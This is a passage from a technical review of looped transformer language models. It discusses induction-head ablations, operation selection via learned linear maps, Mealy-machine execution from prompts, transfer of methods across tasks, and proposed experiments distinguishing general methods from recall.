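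Kapl and colleagues also disabled many of the language models' induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. This harmed the looped and depth-grown models more than the ordinary one. The result fits the variable puzzles of Saunshi and colleagues, where looping mainly helped models look up a value. Both findings concern copying from the context, which is very different from learning a new procedure.

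### Choosing between operations

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested whether one looped block can hold several operations. They trained small models to follow arrows from node to node in a graph for eight hops. Some models could repeat the block only six times, so they had to take more than one hop in some repeats. Their predictions after each repeat sometimes advanced by one node and sometimes by two.

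The researchers then froze a trained model and inserted a small linear map before an extra repeat of the looped block. With one version of the map, the extra repeat correctly advanced by one node on 99.6% of new graphs, compared with 48.2% without the map. With another version, it advanced by two nodes with 98.2% accuracy. The map adjusts each token separately, so it can't follow the arrows itself, and the looped block has to do that.

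The maps appear to select operations that the block has already learned. When Wu and colleagues trained models to advance one node per repeat, the one-node map worked every time but the two-node map worked only 13.2% of the time. For models trained only on the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. Swapping the attention patterns between a one-node run and a two-node run also switched most of the answers, so the choice of operation depends largely on which positions the model attends to.

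The same block can therefore perform different operations depending on the state it receives. This would allow a model to choose a procedure, but the researchers trained the maps and chose which one to use, so the model never had to work out which operation a problem needed. Control also weakened quickly with repeated use. The one-node map gave the right node 93.6% of the time after two uses and 56.3% after three.

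*Inside the Loop* (2026) reports that most of its looped models took about one hop per repeat when they had enough repeats, and several hops per repeat when they didn't. The researchers set the number of repeats, so this shows that looped models can learn different procedures, but not that a model switches between them depending on the problem.

The AI proofs of open mathematical problems remain better evidence that neural networks can choose and combine methods, though not that looping helps.

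### Following a procedure in the prompt

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, gave looped models a complete procedure in the prompt. The procedure was a Mealy machine, a device that is always in one of a few states. A table lists the machine's output and next state for every pair of current state and input symbol. The model reads the table and 32 input symbols, and has to give the machine's last state and output.

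With one repeat per symbol, the models answered every test question correctly. To check that they were running the machine, the researchers replaced the internal state at the eighth symbol with the state from a run on different symbols. In all 237 usable pairs, and in each of ten models, the remaining 24 steps were exactly those that should follow from the new state.

These models can carry out a procedure given to them as data, which is a stronger ability than following one fixed rule. But the table specifies every step, so the models don't have to infer anything from examples. The researchers also caution that some test machines may have had the same structure as machines in the training data.

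The experiment also reveals a problem with adaptive effort. Stopping work on a token once its answer appears saves computation, but the token's state can need further work before later tokens can use it. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer appeared, accuracy fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%, even in models trained in ways that preserved their answers well. Freezing it four repeats later did no harm. The right amount of effort for a token therefore depends on more than its own answer.

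### Carrying a method to another task

Experiments on looped models have mostly tested mild forms of transfer. Wang and colleagues trained a looped model to follow chains of arbitrary two-letter codes for up to eight steps, then tested it on codes it had not seen in these exercises and on chains of 10 to 16 steps. With ordinary looping, it got 89.3% right. The method carried over to new codes and longer chains, but the form of the task stayed the same. On a task that required updating six stored values, accuracy was only 38.5%, or 56.2% when the layers could look back at earlier repeats.

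They also compared the 1.7-billion-parameter model with an unlooped version fine-tuned on the same data. The looped model did better by 0.8 percentage points on the kinds of tasks in that data, but by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on two groups of other tasks, most of which involved reasoning. On eight standard benchmarks, it did better by 1.9 points. These results show little sign of a reasoning method that transfers widely, though such small differences can't rule one out.

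The frozen puzzle solver also failed on almost all tasks from a new collection. The clearest case of a shared method is the mechanism Llama uses to add both numbers and months, and Llama is not a looped model.

A direct test would be to train a looped model on single facts about both teachers and train routes, but on multi-step questions only about teachers. If the model learned a general way of following links, it should be able to answer multi-step questions about train routes immediately, or at least after much less training than a new model needs. Running the same test on unlooped models would show whether looping helps. No such experiment seems to have been published.

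### Many procedures and a selector

Picking the right procedure for a problem is already a simple meta-strategy. Sceptics could argue that an apparent meta-strategy is just a large collection of procedures with a mechanism that picks one, and the results of Wu and colleagues fit that description. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can go beyond its collection.

The regression experiment can test this because its recall method is exactly a collection of stored rules with a selector. Raventós and colleagues gave their models new tasks, each halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the model did no better than recall. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression. It also beat a version of recall that blurred the stored tasks to cover more cases, so a selector over the training tasks can't explain its performance.

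Nobody can list the procedures a language model has stored, so no finite set of questions can rule out a sufficiently large collection of them. But a test can require more separate procedures than any model could store. For example, it could use Mealy machines with eight states, four input symbols and two outputs. Each machine's table has 32 entries, and each entry has 8 × 2 = 16 possible values. That allows 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, different tables, although many describe the same machine with its states renamed.

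The sceptic can reply that running a table is one stored procedure, like ridge regression, and that a selector may choose between such general methods. This is a fair point, and it means a test can rule out a selector only over a particular collection of procedures. Testing a model that had learned both methods would require a problem that neither covers, such as a new kind of rule that the model has to infer from examples.

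The regression experiment could also test whether looping favours general methods over recall. Researchers would train looped and unlooped models with equal computation on increasing numbers of tasks, and find the number at which each switches to ridge regression. If looping does favour general methods, the looped models should switch with fewer tasks.
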